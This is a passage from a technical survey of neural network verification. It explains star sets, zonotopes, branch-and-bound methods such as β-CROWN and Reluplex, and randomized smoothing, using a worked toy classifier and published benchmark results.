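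ReLU and max pooling are harder because their result depends on α in a way that changes within the set. Suppose a pixel has the value −1 + α, which ranges from −3 to 1. The exact method cuts the ImageStar at α = 1. In the part with the larger values the pixel stays as it is, and in the other part the verifier sets it to zero. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) carries this kind of analysis over to other activation functions made of straight pieces. The approximate method keeps one ImageStar and introduces a new weight β for the pixel's output, with the constraints

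$$\beta\ge 0,\qquad \beta\ge -1+\alpha,\qquad \beta\le 0.5+0.25\,\alpha.$$

These are the three sides of the triangle relaxation, so the convex relaxation barrier limits approximate star sets too.

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each block. In the example this is 4 + α when α is at least −1, and 3 otherwise, so the exact method produces two ImageStars. The approximate method again adds one weight, β, with β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6. The upper limit is a constant here, and it can be far above the true maximum. At α = −2, for example, the true maximum is 3, but the constraints still allow 6.

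In the worst case, a ReLU layer with $N$ neurons turns one ImageStar into $2^N$. The approximate method instead adds at most $N$ weights and $3N$ constraints. Both methods must also identify the unstable neurons, and finding the neurons' exact ranges requires solving linear programs. Tran and colleagues estimate that finding the range of every pixel in a layer of size 224 × 224 × 32 would take about ten hours, at 0.01 seconds per program. They therefore compute rough ranges first, from the limits on the individual weights, and solve linear programs only for pixels whose stability is still undecided.

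### The toy classifier as a set

The toy classifier's input square is a star set with centre (0, 0) and two weights, $\alpha_1=x_1$ and $\alpha_2=x_2$, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes $z_1=x_1+x_2$ and $z_2=x_1-x_2$, so the generators become (1, 1) and (1, −1). The resulting set is exactly the diamond from the previous section.

The diamond contains points with all four combinations of signs, so the exact method makes two cuts and obtains four star sets:

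| Signs | Constraint on the weights | Hidden neurons $(h_1,h_2)$ | Shape | Largest $h_1+h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1\ge0,\ z_2\ge0$ | $\alpha_1\ge\lvert\alpha_2\rvert$ | $(\alpha_1+\alpha_2,\ \alpha_1-\alpha_2)$ | triangle | 2 |
| $z_1\ge0,\ z_2\le0$ | $\alpha_2\ge\lvert\alpha_1\rvert$ | $(\alpha_1+\alpha_2,\ 0)$ | segment | 2 |
| $z_1\le0,\ z_2\ge0$ | $-\alpha_2\ge\lvert\alpha_1\rvert$ | $(0,\ \alpha_1-\alpha_2)$ | segment | 2 |
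| $z_1\le0,\ z_2\le0$ | $-\alpha_1\ge\lvert\alpha_2\rvert$ | $(0,\ 0)$ | point | 0 |

The score of class 2 is $h_1+h_2$, so its maximum is 2, below class 1's 2.5. The score of class 3, $h_2-h_1$, is also at most 2. No output is unsafe, so the network is robust.

The approximate star set has two new weights, one per neuron, and gives a maximum of 3 for $h_1+h_2$, the same as the triangle relaxation. A zonotope can't represent the triangle's constraints, so Koller and colleagues enclose each unstable ReLU neuron between two parallel lines with slope $\lambda=u/(u-l)$, the same pair that Fast-Lin uses. Each unstable neuron adds one generator, which covers the gap between the lines. In the toy classifier, $\lambda$ is ½ and the gap is 1, so $h_1+h_2$ is at most $x_1+2$, which has a maximum of 3 again.

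The bound on this sum is the same for both approximations, but the sets are quite different:

| Set for $(h_1,h_2)$ | Area | Range of the class 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, four star sets | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Approximate star set | 3.5 | 0 to 3 |
| Interval box | 4 | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotope | 7 | −1 to 3 |

The zonotope is the largest of the four and includes negative values, which ReLU never returns. It still gives a tighter upper bound on the class 2 score than the box, because it leaves out the corner at (2, 2). The size of an enclosing set therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it can be used to prove a given property.

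### ImageStars on VGG16 and VGG19

Tran and colleagues tested the method on VGG16 and VGG19, two large classifiers for photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. VGG16 has 138 million parameters. They did not use ε-balls. For each of 20 photographs of bell peppers, they ran the DeepFool attack to obtain an adversarial image, and then considered the images a fraction $l$ of the way from the original to the adversarial one:

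$$x=x_0+(l+\delta)\,(x_{\mathrm{adv}}-x_0),\qquad 0\le\delta\le\delta_{\max}.$$

This set is a short line segment with a single weight, δ. Approximate ImageStars proved robustness for 85% of the images on VGG16 and for 95% or 100% on VGG19, with $l$ from 96% to 98% and $\delta_{\max}$ of $10^{-7}$ or $2\times10^{-7}$. DeepPoly proved robustness for the same percentages of images and usually took about as long, between five and six minutes per setting.

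For one photograph they also compared the exact and approximate methods. The table gives some of the results.

| Network | $l$ | $\delta_{\max}$ | Exact method | Approximate method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 50% | $2\times10^{-7}$ | robust, 64 s | robust, 59 s |
| VGG16 | 98% | $2\times10^{-7}$ | robust, 64 s | robust, 60 s |
| VGG19 | 50% | $10^{-7}$ | robust, 234 s | robust, 72 s |
| VGG19 | 50% | $2\times10^{-7}$ | robust, 1,770 s | robust, 197 s |
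| VGG19 | 98% | $10^{-7}$ | not robust, 68 s | unknown, 64 s |
| VGG19 | 98% | $2\times10^{-7}$ | not robust, 205 s | unknown, 107 s |

In one case, doubling the segment's length made the exact method more than seven times slower, because the longer segment crossed more points where a neuron switches on or off. At 98%, the exact method found images that VGG19 labels as strawberries.

Passing a continuous set through networks of this size was a notable result in 2020, but the sets were tiny. Even if the attack had turned a black pixel white, moving along the segment would change that pixel by at most 0.00005 of a brightness level. A full ε-ball would need 150,528 generators of 150,528 numbers each, or about 180 gigabytes in double precision before the first layer. Tran and colleagues acknowledged that all existing methods, including their own, handled large networks only for small input sets.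 The approximate method avoids the growing number of sets but still needs a lot of memory. Just a hundred unstable neurons in VGG19's first ReLU layer would produce an ImageStar of about 2.4 gigabytes.

Tran and colleagues' comparison on MNIST used larger sets, in which the brightest pixels (15 to 25 per image on average) could independently take any value in a narrow range near black. On the medium-sized of three networks, approximate ImageStars proved 88 of 100 images robust in the hardest setting, and DeepPoly proved 38. A zonotope method proved none on any network. However, Tran and colleagues used their own implementations of both competing methods. When they ran the developers' implementation of the zonotope verifier DeepZ on a CIFAR-10 network, ImageStars proved only slightly more images robust than DeepZ did, and DeepZ was faster on the larger input sets because it solves no linear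 programs.

### What the tools do with sets now

Five verifiers in the 2026 competition rely mainly on these shapes. The table condenses the descriptions that their developers gave to Ladner and colleagues.

| Tool | Sets | Procedure | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | star sets | searches for counterexamples by running sample inputs, then tries tighter and tighter star sets, up to exact ones | ordinary processor |
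| n2v | star sets, zonotopes, boxes | Python successor to NNV; solves linear programs in batches | both |
| nnenum | star sets, with ImageStar operations | starts with coarse sets and refines them, up to an exact answer | ordinary processor |
| CORA | zonotopes | processes many zonotopes at once and splits on inputs and neurons | graphics processor |
| PyRAT | several kinds of zonotope | splits on inputs for small problems and on neurons for large ReLU networks | both |

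NNV and n2v also have a sampling-based mode, which gives weaker guarantees. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes PyRAT's method as abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values.

NNV now offers a third kind of star set, the relaxed star set, which is looser than the approximate one and saves time by solving fewer linear programs. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) states that the relaxed set contains the approximate set, which contains the exact one. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) compared all three on ACAS Xu, a set of small collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. For one property with 20 instances and a limit of 15 minutes each, exact star sets proved 8 instances and ran out of time on 9. Approximate star sets proved 10, which shows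 that an incomplete method can prove more than a complete one when time is limited. They took 0.7 seconds on average, against 58 for the exact method. Relaxed star sets took 0.3 seconds and proved one instance.

Image classifiers remain difficult for star sets. NNV's approximate star sets proved none of 30 queries about convolutional networks from the OVAL21 benchmark, although the tool found ten counterexamples. On a small residual network for MNIST, a relaxed version did much better, proving all 25 test images robust even at ε = 8/255 in about 35 seconds. Tumlin and colleagues aim for breadth. They present these experiments as demonstrations of what the tool can handle and acknowledge that specialised tools may be faster or stronger. The same star-set definition works for a video if the centre and generators are videos, and for uncertain weights if the generators come from the weights.

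CORA's developers chose zonotopes for speed, because propagating one takes only matrix operations, which suit graphics processors. To recover some precision, Koller and colleagues use the fact that the input and output zonotopes are projections of the same cube, so a condition on the output is also a condition on the weights of the input. In the toy classifier, the zonotope bound on the class 2 score is $x_1+2$, so a score of 2.5 is possible only if $x_1\ge0.5$. The verifier can discard the rest of the square and repeat the propagation on the part that remains. There, both ReLU inputs lie in [−0.5, 2], the slope λ rises to 0.8, and the new bound is $1.6x_1+0.8\le 2.4$. This is below 2.5, which proves the property that the first pass could not. In their experiments, the refinement cut the average number of subproblems by 60% on ACAS Xu and by 65% on a set of sentence classifiers.

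Koller and colleagues also compared CORA with the 2024 competition results of other tools. On 180 queries about fully connected image classifiers, CORA settled 146 and nnenum, which uses star sets, settled 26. The difference came entirely from CORA finding more counterexamples, since nnenum proved 20 of the properties and CORA 18. On 100 convolutional image classifiers, however, CORA also proved about twice as many properties as nnenum, 90 against 44. CORA ran on a laptop and nnenum on the competition's servers, so the hardware did not favour CORA.

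### What a set gives beyond a margin

Verifying a classifier requires only the sign of each margin. A single star set for the last layer also gives lower and upper bounds on every output and shows which combinations of outputs can occur together. The verifier can check a new output condition against the same set without passing anything through the network again.

Exact star sets also give every counterexample at once. Each output is described by the same weights as the input it came from, so restricting the output set to the unsafe region also picks out the inputs responsible. In the variant of the toy classifier where class 1 scores 1.9 instead of 2.5, the star set with both neurons on has a class 2 score of $2\alpha_1$, so its failing inputs are those with $x_1\ge0.95$ and $|x_2|\le x_1$. The two segments each add a tiny triangle at one of the right-hand corners of the square. In total,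 about 2.6% of the square fails. An attack would have returned one point from this region, and a bound on the margin would have shown at most that a counterexample might exist.

The ranges of all outputs matter more when the network returns a signal or an image instead of scores. In *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool*, Pal and Johnson (2022) carried out what they believed was the first reachability analysis of an autoencoder. Their network reconstructed a sensor signal with 100 time points, and they needed limits on the output at each point to compare with the range a controller could accept. NNV already computed such limits, so they could start from the ImageStar and replace its images with signals.

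## What do verifiers do when the bounds are too loose?

When the bounds leave a property undecided, a verifier can split the problem into cases. ReLU networks suit this approach because a neuron becomes linear once the sign of its input is fixed, which removes its relaxation error. With enough cases, the answer becomes exact, but the number of cases can double with every unstable neuron.

### Why exact verification is hard

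*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its input and output. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known algorithm always finds one, or rules one out, in time polynomial in the network's size.

Their proof turns a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to find true/false values that satisfy every clause. In the network, each variable is an input with the value 0 or 1, and "not r" is 1 − r. A clause with entries $q_1,q_2,q_3$ needs a single ReLU neuron:

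$$y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3).$$

A clause's result is 1 if at least one of its entries is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output neuron adds up the results of all $n$ clauses, so it can reach $n$ only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach $n$ would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and therefore every other problem in NP.

Network inputs are continuous, so the proof must also force each input $x$ close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1+\delta)$ for a small $\delta$ and require the sum to lie between 0 and $\delta$. As stated, this condition also admits $x=½$, where the sum is 0. Requiring a sum of at least $\delta/2$ fixes this, and the rest of the argument still works.

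### The first complete solvers

Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It gives every ReLU neuron one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into an "on" and an "off" case only after repairing it five times. If a case leads to contradictory bounds, Reluplex looks for the earlier split that caused the contradiction, and can sometimes undo several splits at once.

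Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the 45 collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu, which have 300 ReLU neurons each. Reluplex proved a property about the networks' advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower for 41 of them, and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, but the deepest chain of splits averaged only 47. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons often tightened the bounds enough to fix all the others.

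They also tested local robustness around five inputs. For one of them, increasing the radius from 0.01 to 0.1 made the proof take more than 2,000 times as long. It took 6 seconds at 0.01, 221 at 0.025, 1,331 at 0.05 and 14,560 at 0.1.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, instead translated the whole network into a form that existing optimisation software can solve. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with input $z$ in $[l,u]$ and output $h$, the constraints are

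$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le z-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

The variable $a$ selects which half of the ReLU function applies. If $a=0$, the third constraint forces $h$ to be 0. If $a=1$, the fourth becomes $h\le z$, which together with $h\ge z$ gives $h=z$.

If $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints describe the triangle relaxation. In the toy classifier, the impossible point that the relaxation allows has both neurons at 1.5 and both switches at 0.75. An integer solver typically starts from the relaxed problem and then fixes switches at 0 or 1 until no such impossible values remain.

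With this encoding, Tjeng and colleagues determined the exact robustness of an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLU neurons at ε = 0.1. They found an input in the perturbation set that the classifier mislabeled for 4.38% of the test images, and proved all the others robust. This took 3.5 seconds per image on average. The speed depended on good limits on each neuron's range. The average rose to 4,598 seconds when they replaced $l$ and $u$ with a symmetric range from $-M$ to $M$, where $M$ is the larger of $-l$ and $u$. They also reported finding exact critical radii 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, although they took Reluplex's times from another paper instead of running it themselves.

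### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers now use branch and bound, which combines case splits with fast bounds:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set.
2. If the bound is positive, the property is proved. Otherwise, pick an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one with $z\ge0$ and one with $z\le0$.
3. Bound the margin in each subproblem, and drop every subproblem whose bound is positive.
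4. Split the remaining subproblems in the same way, until none is left or a counterexample turns up.

The subproblems form a tree with the original problem at its root. A proof is complete when every leaf has a positive bound.

For the toy classifier, CROWN could not prove the margin of class 1 over class 2, which is $2.5-h_1-h_2$. Two splits are enough:

| Subproblem | Upper bound on $h_1+h_2$ | Bound on the margin | Next step |
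|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | $x_1+2\le3$ | −0.5 | split neuron 1 |
| $z_1\le0$ | $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+1\le2$ | 0.5 | proved |
| $z_1\ge0$ | $\tfrac32x_1+\tfrac12x_2+1\le3$ | −0.5 | split neuron 2 |
| $z_1\ge0,\ z_2\ge0$ | $2x_1\le2$ | 0.5 | proved |
| $z_1\ge0,\ z_2\le0$ | $x_1+x_2\le2$ | 0.5 | proved |

The three proved subproblems cover the whole square, so the margin is always at least 0.5. The exact star-set method needed four sets for the same network because it cut at every sign change, whereas branch and bound did not need to split the second neuron in the half where the first one is off. A split may not improve the bound at first. In the table, the bound for $z_1\ge0$ is still −0.5, and only the next split raises it.

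If class 1 scored 1.9 instead of 2.5, the subproblem with both neurons on would have a bound of −0.1. All neurons are linear there, so the bound has no relaxation error and the input (1, 0) is a real counterexample. Branch and bound is complete because in the worst case it splits every unstable neuron, and each remaining subproblem is then an ordinary linear program.

Real trees are much larger. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* reports sizes of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for the trees that α,β-CROWN built for five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

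### Splits inside bound propagation

Early versions of branch and bound solved a linear program for every subproblem. A linear program can include a split as one more constraint, but linear programs are slow to solve and do not run well on graphics processors. CROWN is fast, but its last step minimises a linear function over a box. A split such as $x_1-x_2\ge0$ cuts diagonally through the box, so the closed formula for the minimum no longer applies.

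*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this with Lagrange multipliers, which move a constraint into the function being minimised. For a split $z\ge0$, the verifier subtracts $\beta z$ from the function, where $\beta\ge0$, and for a split $z\le0$, it adds $\beta z$. Neither change can raise the function at inputs that satisfy the split. The minimum of the changed function over the whole box is therefore a valid lower bound for the subproblem, and the closed formula works again.

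No margin in the toy classifier needs this, but the lower end of the class 2 score shows the effect. When both neurons are on, the score is $2x_1$. Its minimum over the square is −2, although a sum of two ReLU outputs can never be negative. With one multiplier per split, the verifier minimises

$$2x_1-\beta_1(x_1+x_2)-\beta_2(x_1-x_2).$$

If both multipliers are ½, the expression is $x_1$ and the bound rises to −1. If both are 1, everything cancels and the bound is 0, which is exact.

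In a deeper network, the verifier adds each multiplier to the coefficient of the split neuron during the backward pass. It then improves the multipliers by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does with the slopes. Some subproblems contain no inputs because their splits contradict each other. Suitable multipliers can raise the bound of such a subproblem above zero, and the verifier can then discard it.

According to Wang and colleagues, β-CROWN solves a problem equivalent to the linear program with splits, and usually gives better bounds when it also tightens the ranges of neurons in earlier layers. On standard CIFAR-10 robustness problems, it made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster than versions based on linear programs. If the search stops early, the lowest bound among the current subproblems is still sound for the original problem. With early stopping, β-CROWN certified more images than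 semidefinite programming in about a thousandth of the time.

### Which neuron to split

Splitting a well-chosen neuron can close a branch after a few splits, while splitting a poorly chosen one leaves two subproblems about as hard as their parent. BaBSR, a widely used rule, uses the current bounds to estimate how much each split would improve the result. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes BaBSR's top candidates, computes the bounds after each split, and picks the split with the best bounds.

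Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extend this test to two levels of splits. They use it only near the top of the tree, because a bad split there affects every subproblem below it. One of their scoring rules counts how many unstable neurons become fixed in each half. If the counts are $a$ and $b$, the score is

$$\frac{ab}{a+b+1}.$$

A split that fixes five neurons in each half scores about 2.3, while one that fixes nine and one scores 0.8. The rule gives balanced splits higher scores because the verifier has to finish both halves. The trial splits can also help the rest of the search. If a neuron is on in both halves of a trial split, it is on in the whole subproblem and never needs a split of its own.

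The gains from lookahead branching depend on the verifier. In Marabou, lookahead raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 out of 235 on a benchmark about patterns of active neurons. On four MNIST networks with 500 problems each, the change ranged from three fewer solved problems to eleven more. In α,β-CROWN, Davis and colleagues compared lookahead with FSB on six convolutional networks for MNIST, CIFAR and TinyImageNet. Lookahead was 15% to 24% faster on robust images that needed branch and bound, but it proved 413 of them robust, only two more than FSB.

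Verifiers can also save time by skipping parts of the tree. *Mining Verdict Boundaries* found that the bound almost never falls along a branch. In α,β-CROWN, it rose or stayed the same in at least 96.6% of the steps from a subproblem to its child. It can fall because the verifier chooses new slopes α for every subproblem, and the new relaxation may include values that the old one excluded. Since such drops are rare, the method makes several splits at once, then searches along the branch for the point where the bound becomes positive. This cut the average time by 17% to 30% on 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems.

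### Reusing what one subproblem proves

Plain branch and bound treats subproblems separately, although a proof in one branch can help in others. Suppose that the verifier has proved the case where neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. Any counterexample must then differ from this pattern somewhere. With the switches from the mixed-integer encoding, this becomes a linear constraint:

$$a_1+a_2+(1-a_3)\le2.$$

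Such constraints are called cutting planes because they cut away part of the relaxed problem without removing any possible counterexample. If the proof also works without the split on neuron 3, the stronger constraint $a_1+a_2\le1$ holds.

α,β-CROWN combines β-CROWN with two cutting-plane methods, according to its developers' description in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues. GCP-CROWN allows general cutting planes in bound propagation, and BICCOS derives the planes from the branch-and-bound search. For small networks, the tool can also use the mixed-integer encoding, with neuron ranges from α-CROWN.

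NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, stores what it learns as logical clauses. The same proof would give the clause "neuron 1 is off, or neuron 2 is off, or neuron 3 is on". If the search later reaches a subproblem where neurons 1 and 2 are on, the clause fixes neuron 3 as on, and the verifier can skip the case where it is off. Solvers for logical problems such as 3-SAT have long learned clauses this way.

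Clip-and-Verify, a 2025 extension of α,β-CROWN, uses linear constraints to shrink the region that a subproblem has to cover. In the toy classifier, the open subproblem $z_1\ge0$ had the upper bound $\tfrac32x_1+\tfrac12x_2+1$ on the class 2 score. A counterexample needs a score of at least 2.5, so it must satisfy $3x_1+x_2\ge3$. Since neither input exceeds 1, this leaves only $x_1\ge\tfrac23$ and $x_2\ge0$. In the smaller box, $z_2$ lies between −⅓ and 1, and the upper line for the second neuron becomes $0.75z_2+0.25$. The new bound on the score is

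$$1.75x_1+0.25x_2+0.25\le2.25.$$

This is below 2.5, so the subproblem is proved without a second split.

### When it is better to split the input

A verifier can halve the range of an input instead of fixing the sign of a neuron. In the toy classifier, splitting $x_1$ at 0 gives margin bounds of about 1.17 for the left half and −0.17 for the right half. Splitting the right half again at 0.5 gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1, which completes the proof in two splits, the same number as neuron splitting needed.

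The methods differ when the true margin is small. If class 1 scored 2.1, the two neuron splits would still be enough, because they remove all relaxation error. Halving the range of $x_1$ would take five splits. Each halving tightens the bound, but no finite number of halvings makes it exact.

Input splitting works best for networks with few inputs. A smaller input box narrows the ranges of all neurons at once and can fix many of them. Tjeng and colleagues expected splitting to help most in that situation. It also needs no special treatment for activation functions that are not piecewise linear. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so halving each input's range once creates just 32 boxes.

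A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each input's range once would create $2^{3072}$ boxes. Halving only a few ranges usually does little to tighten the bounds. If each input contributes a similar small amount to a neuron's pre-activation value, fixing one input narrows that neuron's range by about one part in 3,072. Splitting a neuron removes that neuron's whole relaxation error, however many inputs feed into it.

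### Branching over which pixels may change

The ε-ball lets every pixel change slightly. Another kind of perturbation lets an attacker choose a few pixels and change only those, to any value. There are about $2.4\times10^{12}$ ways to choose five pixels in an MNIST image. A single bound covering all these choices is often too loose, and checking each choice separately would take far too long.

Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, use branch and bound to narrow down where the changed pixels are. If the attacker may change $k$ pixels, each subproblem has a focus set $S$ of pixels and a level $l$, and at most $k-l$ of the changed pixels may lie outside $S$. The verifier can bound a linear function over such a subproblem without listing the choices:

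1. For each pixel, compute how far it could lower the function if it took its worst value.
2. Select the $l$ pixels in $S$ with the largest effect.
3. Select the $k-l$ pixels with the largest effect from all the others.
4. Subtract the effects of the selected pixels from the function's value at the original image.

In one example, an image has eight pixels, of which four may change. The focus set is {1, 3, 7, 8} and the level is 2. Without restrictions, changing pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6 would do the most damage, but all four are outside the focus set. The subproblem allows only two of them to change, so its worst case is to change pixels 1, 2, 4 and 7, which gives a tighter bound.

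If the bound is still too loose, the verifier can replace the focus set with smaller, overlapping sets. At level 2, every pair of pixels from the original set must appear together in at least one of them. For example, {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} can replace {1, 3, 7, 8}. When the focus set has only $l$ pixels left, the verifier creates one subproblem for each remaining pixel, adds that pixel to the focus set and raises the level by one. Once all $k$ positions are fixed, it passes any unresolved case to a mixed-integer solver. A sampling step at the start estimates which level would lead to the fastest proof.

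Deng and colleagues tested the method on 13 networks, after excluding images for which they already knew an adversarial example. With a time limit of 30 minutes for most networks, it proved 2,799 of 3,189 cases. The success rate fell from 99.8% for three changed pixels to 57% for six. For five pixels, it proved 641 of 740 cases, while the best earlier tool proved 375 and an older one proved 100.

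FocusBranch's improvement comes partly from branching and partly from bounding many subproblems at once, which the best earlier tool cannot do. On convolutional networks, bounding subproblems together accounts for much of its advantage. Nearly all the tests used MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. On the only CIFAR-10 network, FocusBranch proved four of five cases for three changed pixels.

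### Why the worst case stays exponential

None of these techniques removes the exponential worst case. A network with $n$ unstable neurons has up to $2^n$ on/off combinations, and the NP-completeness proof makes it unlikely that any algorithm can avoid exponential growth on every network. If a verifier had to check every combination, a thousandfold speedup would let it handle only about ten more unstable neurons in the same time.

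In practice, verifiers close most branches early, and the total size of the network says little about the time needed. Tjeng and colleagues measured this on MNIST at ε = 0.1, with a limit of 20 minutes per image:

| Network and training | ReLU neurons | Unstable, on average | Rival classes ruled out by bounds alone | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, linear relaxation | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 of 9 | 3.5 s |
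| Small convolutional, adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 of 9 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, linear relaxation | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 of 9 | 46 s |
| Fully connected, semidefinite relaxation | 500 | 298 | 0 of 9 | 312 s |

The first two networks have the same architecture, but the one with 4.5 times as many unstable neurons took almost 40 times as long. Its 546 unstable neurons allow about $10^{164}$ combinations, yet the solver decided all but 3% of the test images. The smallest network was the slowest. It had about as many unstable neurons as the largest one, but the initial bounds ruled out none of its rival classes, and the solver left about 16% of its images undecided.

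Verification is still possible when more neurons are unstable, but its running time is harder to predict and timeouts are more likely. The number of unstable neurons depends strongly on how the network was trained, and Tjeng and colleagues suggested adding a term to the training objective that rewards stable neurons. Networks that output an image are also harder to verify because each of their many pixel bounds may need its own search tree.

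## What can be guaranteed by sampling?

A verifier can run the network on many randomly altered images instead of computing bounds, and draw a statistical conclusion, which is weaker than a proof. Each sample needs only one forward pass, so the method works on any network that is practical to run. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that covers every image in the perturbation set but applies only to a modified classifier, while the guarantee from conformal inference applies to the original network but covers only most of the set.

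### Why proofs stall on large image models

The first layer of VGG16 alone has 3.2 million ReLU neurons. If one percent were unstable, a complete verifier might have to split 32,000 neurons, whereas the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues handled a few hundred per image. Incomplete methods avoid the splitting, but their relaxation error builds up from layer to layer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that no exact method had gone beyond about 100,000 activations, and only on networks whose training limited what they could learn. Ladner and colleagues report that 18 of the 3,618 instances in the 2026 competition concern VGG16.

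Deterministic proofs can work for large networks that are designed for them. If a network's layers guarantee that no margin changes by more than $L$ per unit of Euclidean distance, then a smallest margin of $m$ at the original image proves robustness up to distance $m/L$, without any case splits. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this approach to models with billions of parameters. The approach is of little use for existing classifiers that were not designed this way, because their global limits tend to be very loose.

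### A classifier that takes a vote

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$. Given an image $x$, the smoothed classifier returns the label that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of $x$:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\bigl(f(x+\eta)=c\bigr),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The noise $\eta$ adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

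1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label, A, as the candidate.
2. Run $f$ on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often A comes up.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound $p_A$ on the true probability of A. The bound may exceed the true probability with a chance of at most α, which they set to 0.001.
4. If $p_A$ is above ½, return A with the certified radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Otherwise abstain.

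The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and $p_A=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64. Label A has to receive about 90,300 of the 100,000 votes for the bound on $p_A$ to be 0.9.

The formula comes from a worst case. Among all classifiers that give label A to 90% of the noisy copies, the proof looks for the one that loses votes fastest as the image moves in some direction. This classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. Since 90% of the copies lie on one side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.64. After a change δ, label A still receives at least the share

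$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

A change of length 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the votes, and a change of length 0.64 leaves half. The vote alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the classifier with the flat boundary changes its label just beyond 0.64. The proof uses no information about the layers of $f$, so it holds for a network of any size or architecture.

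### What a smoothing certificate covers

The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. A radius of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, 25 levels in each of 100 pixels, or 8 levels in each of 1,000. The largest ε-ball that fits within the radius has ε equal to the radius divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a certified radius of 0.64 therefore covers the ε-ball for ε up to about 2.9/255. On a photograph with 150,528 values, the same radius covers it only up to 0.4/255.

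The certificate applies only to $g$, not to the label that $f$ gives a single image without noise. Anyone who wants the protection must therefore deploy the voting classifier. Ordinary predictions need fewer votes than certificates. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to classify an ImageNet photograph with 100 copies, and the classifier abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker inside the certified radius cannot change the label of $g$, but can sometimes make the vote so close that the program abstains.

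Each certificate can also be wrong, with probability at most α, if the random copies overstate the support for A. This risk comes from the verifier's random noise and does not depend on what an attacker does later. If the copies do not overstate the support, the certificate holds for every image within the radius. With α = 0.001, a run over 500 images produces at most 0.5 false certificates on average.

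*LipNeXt* argues that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that a lower rate requires many more samples. Whether it does depends on the radius. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius certified by the same 90,300 votes only from 0.641 to 0.636. The reduction is larger near the maximum radius. Even when all 100,000 copies get the same label, $p_A$ cannot exceed $\alpha^{1/100000}$, which limits the radius at σ = 0.5 to 1.91 for the larger α and 1.82 for the smaller.

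### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

A network trained without noisy images is usually a poor base classifier. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results for smoothing with uniform noise, where the certified radius limits the sum of absolute pixel changes instead of the Euclidean distance. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 69.8% with training on noisy images and 10.2% without it, which is about the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes.

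Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images too. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and certified 500 test images at 110 seconds each:

| Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without perturbation | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
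| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

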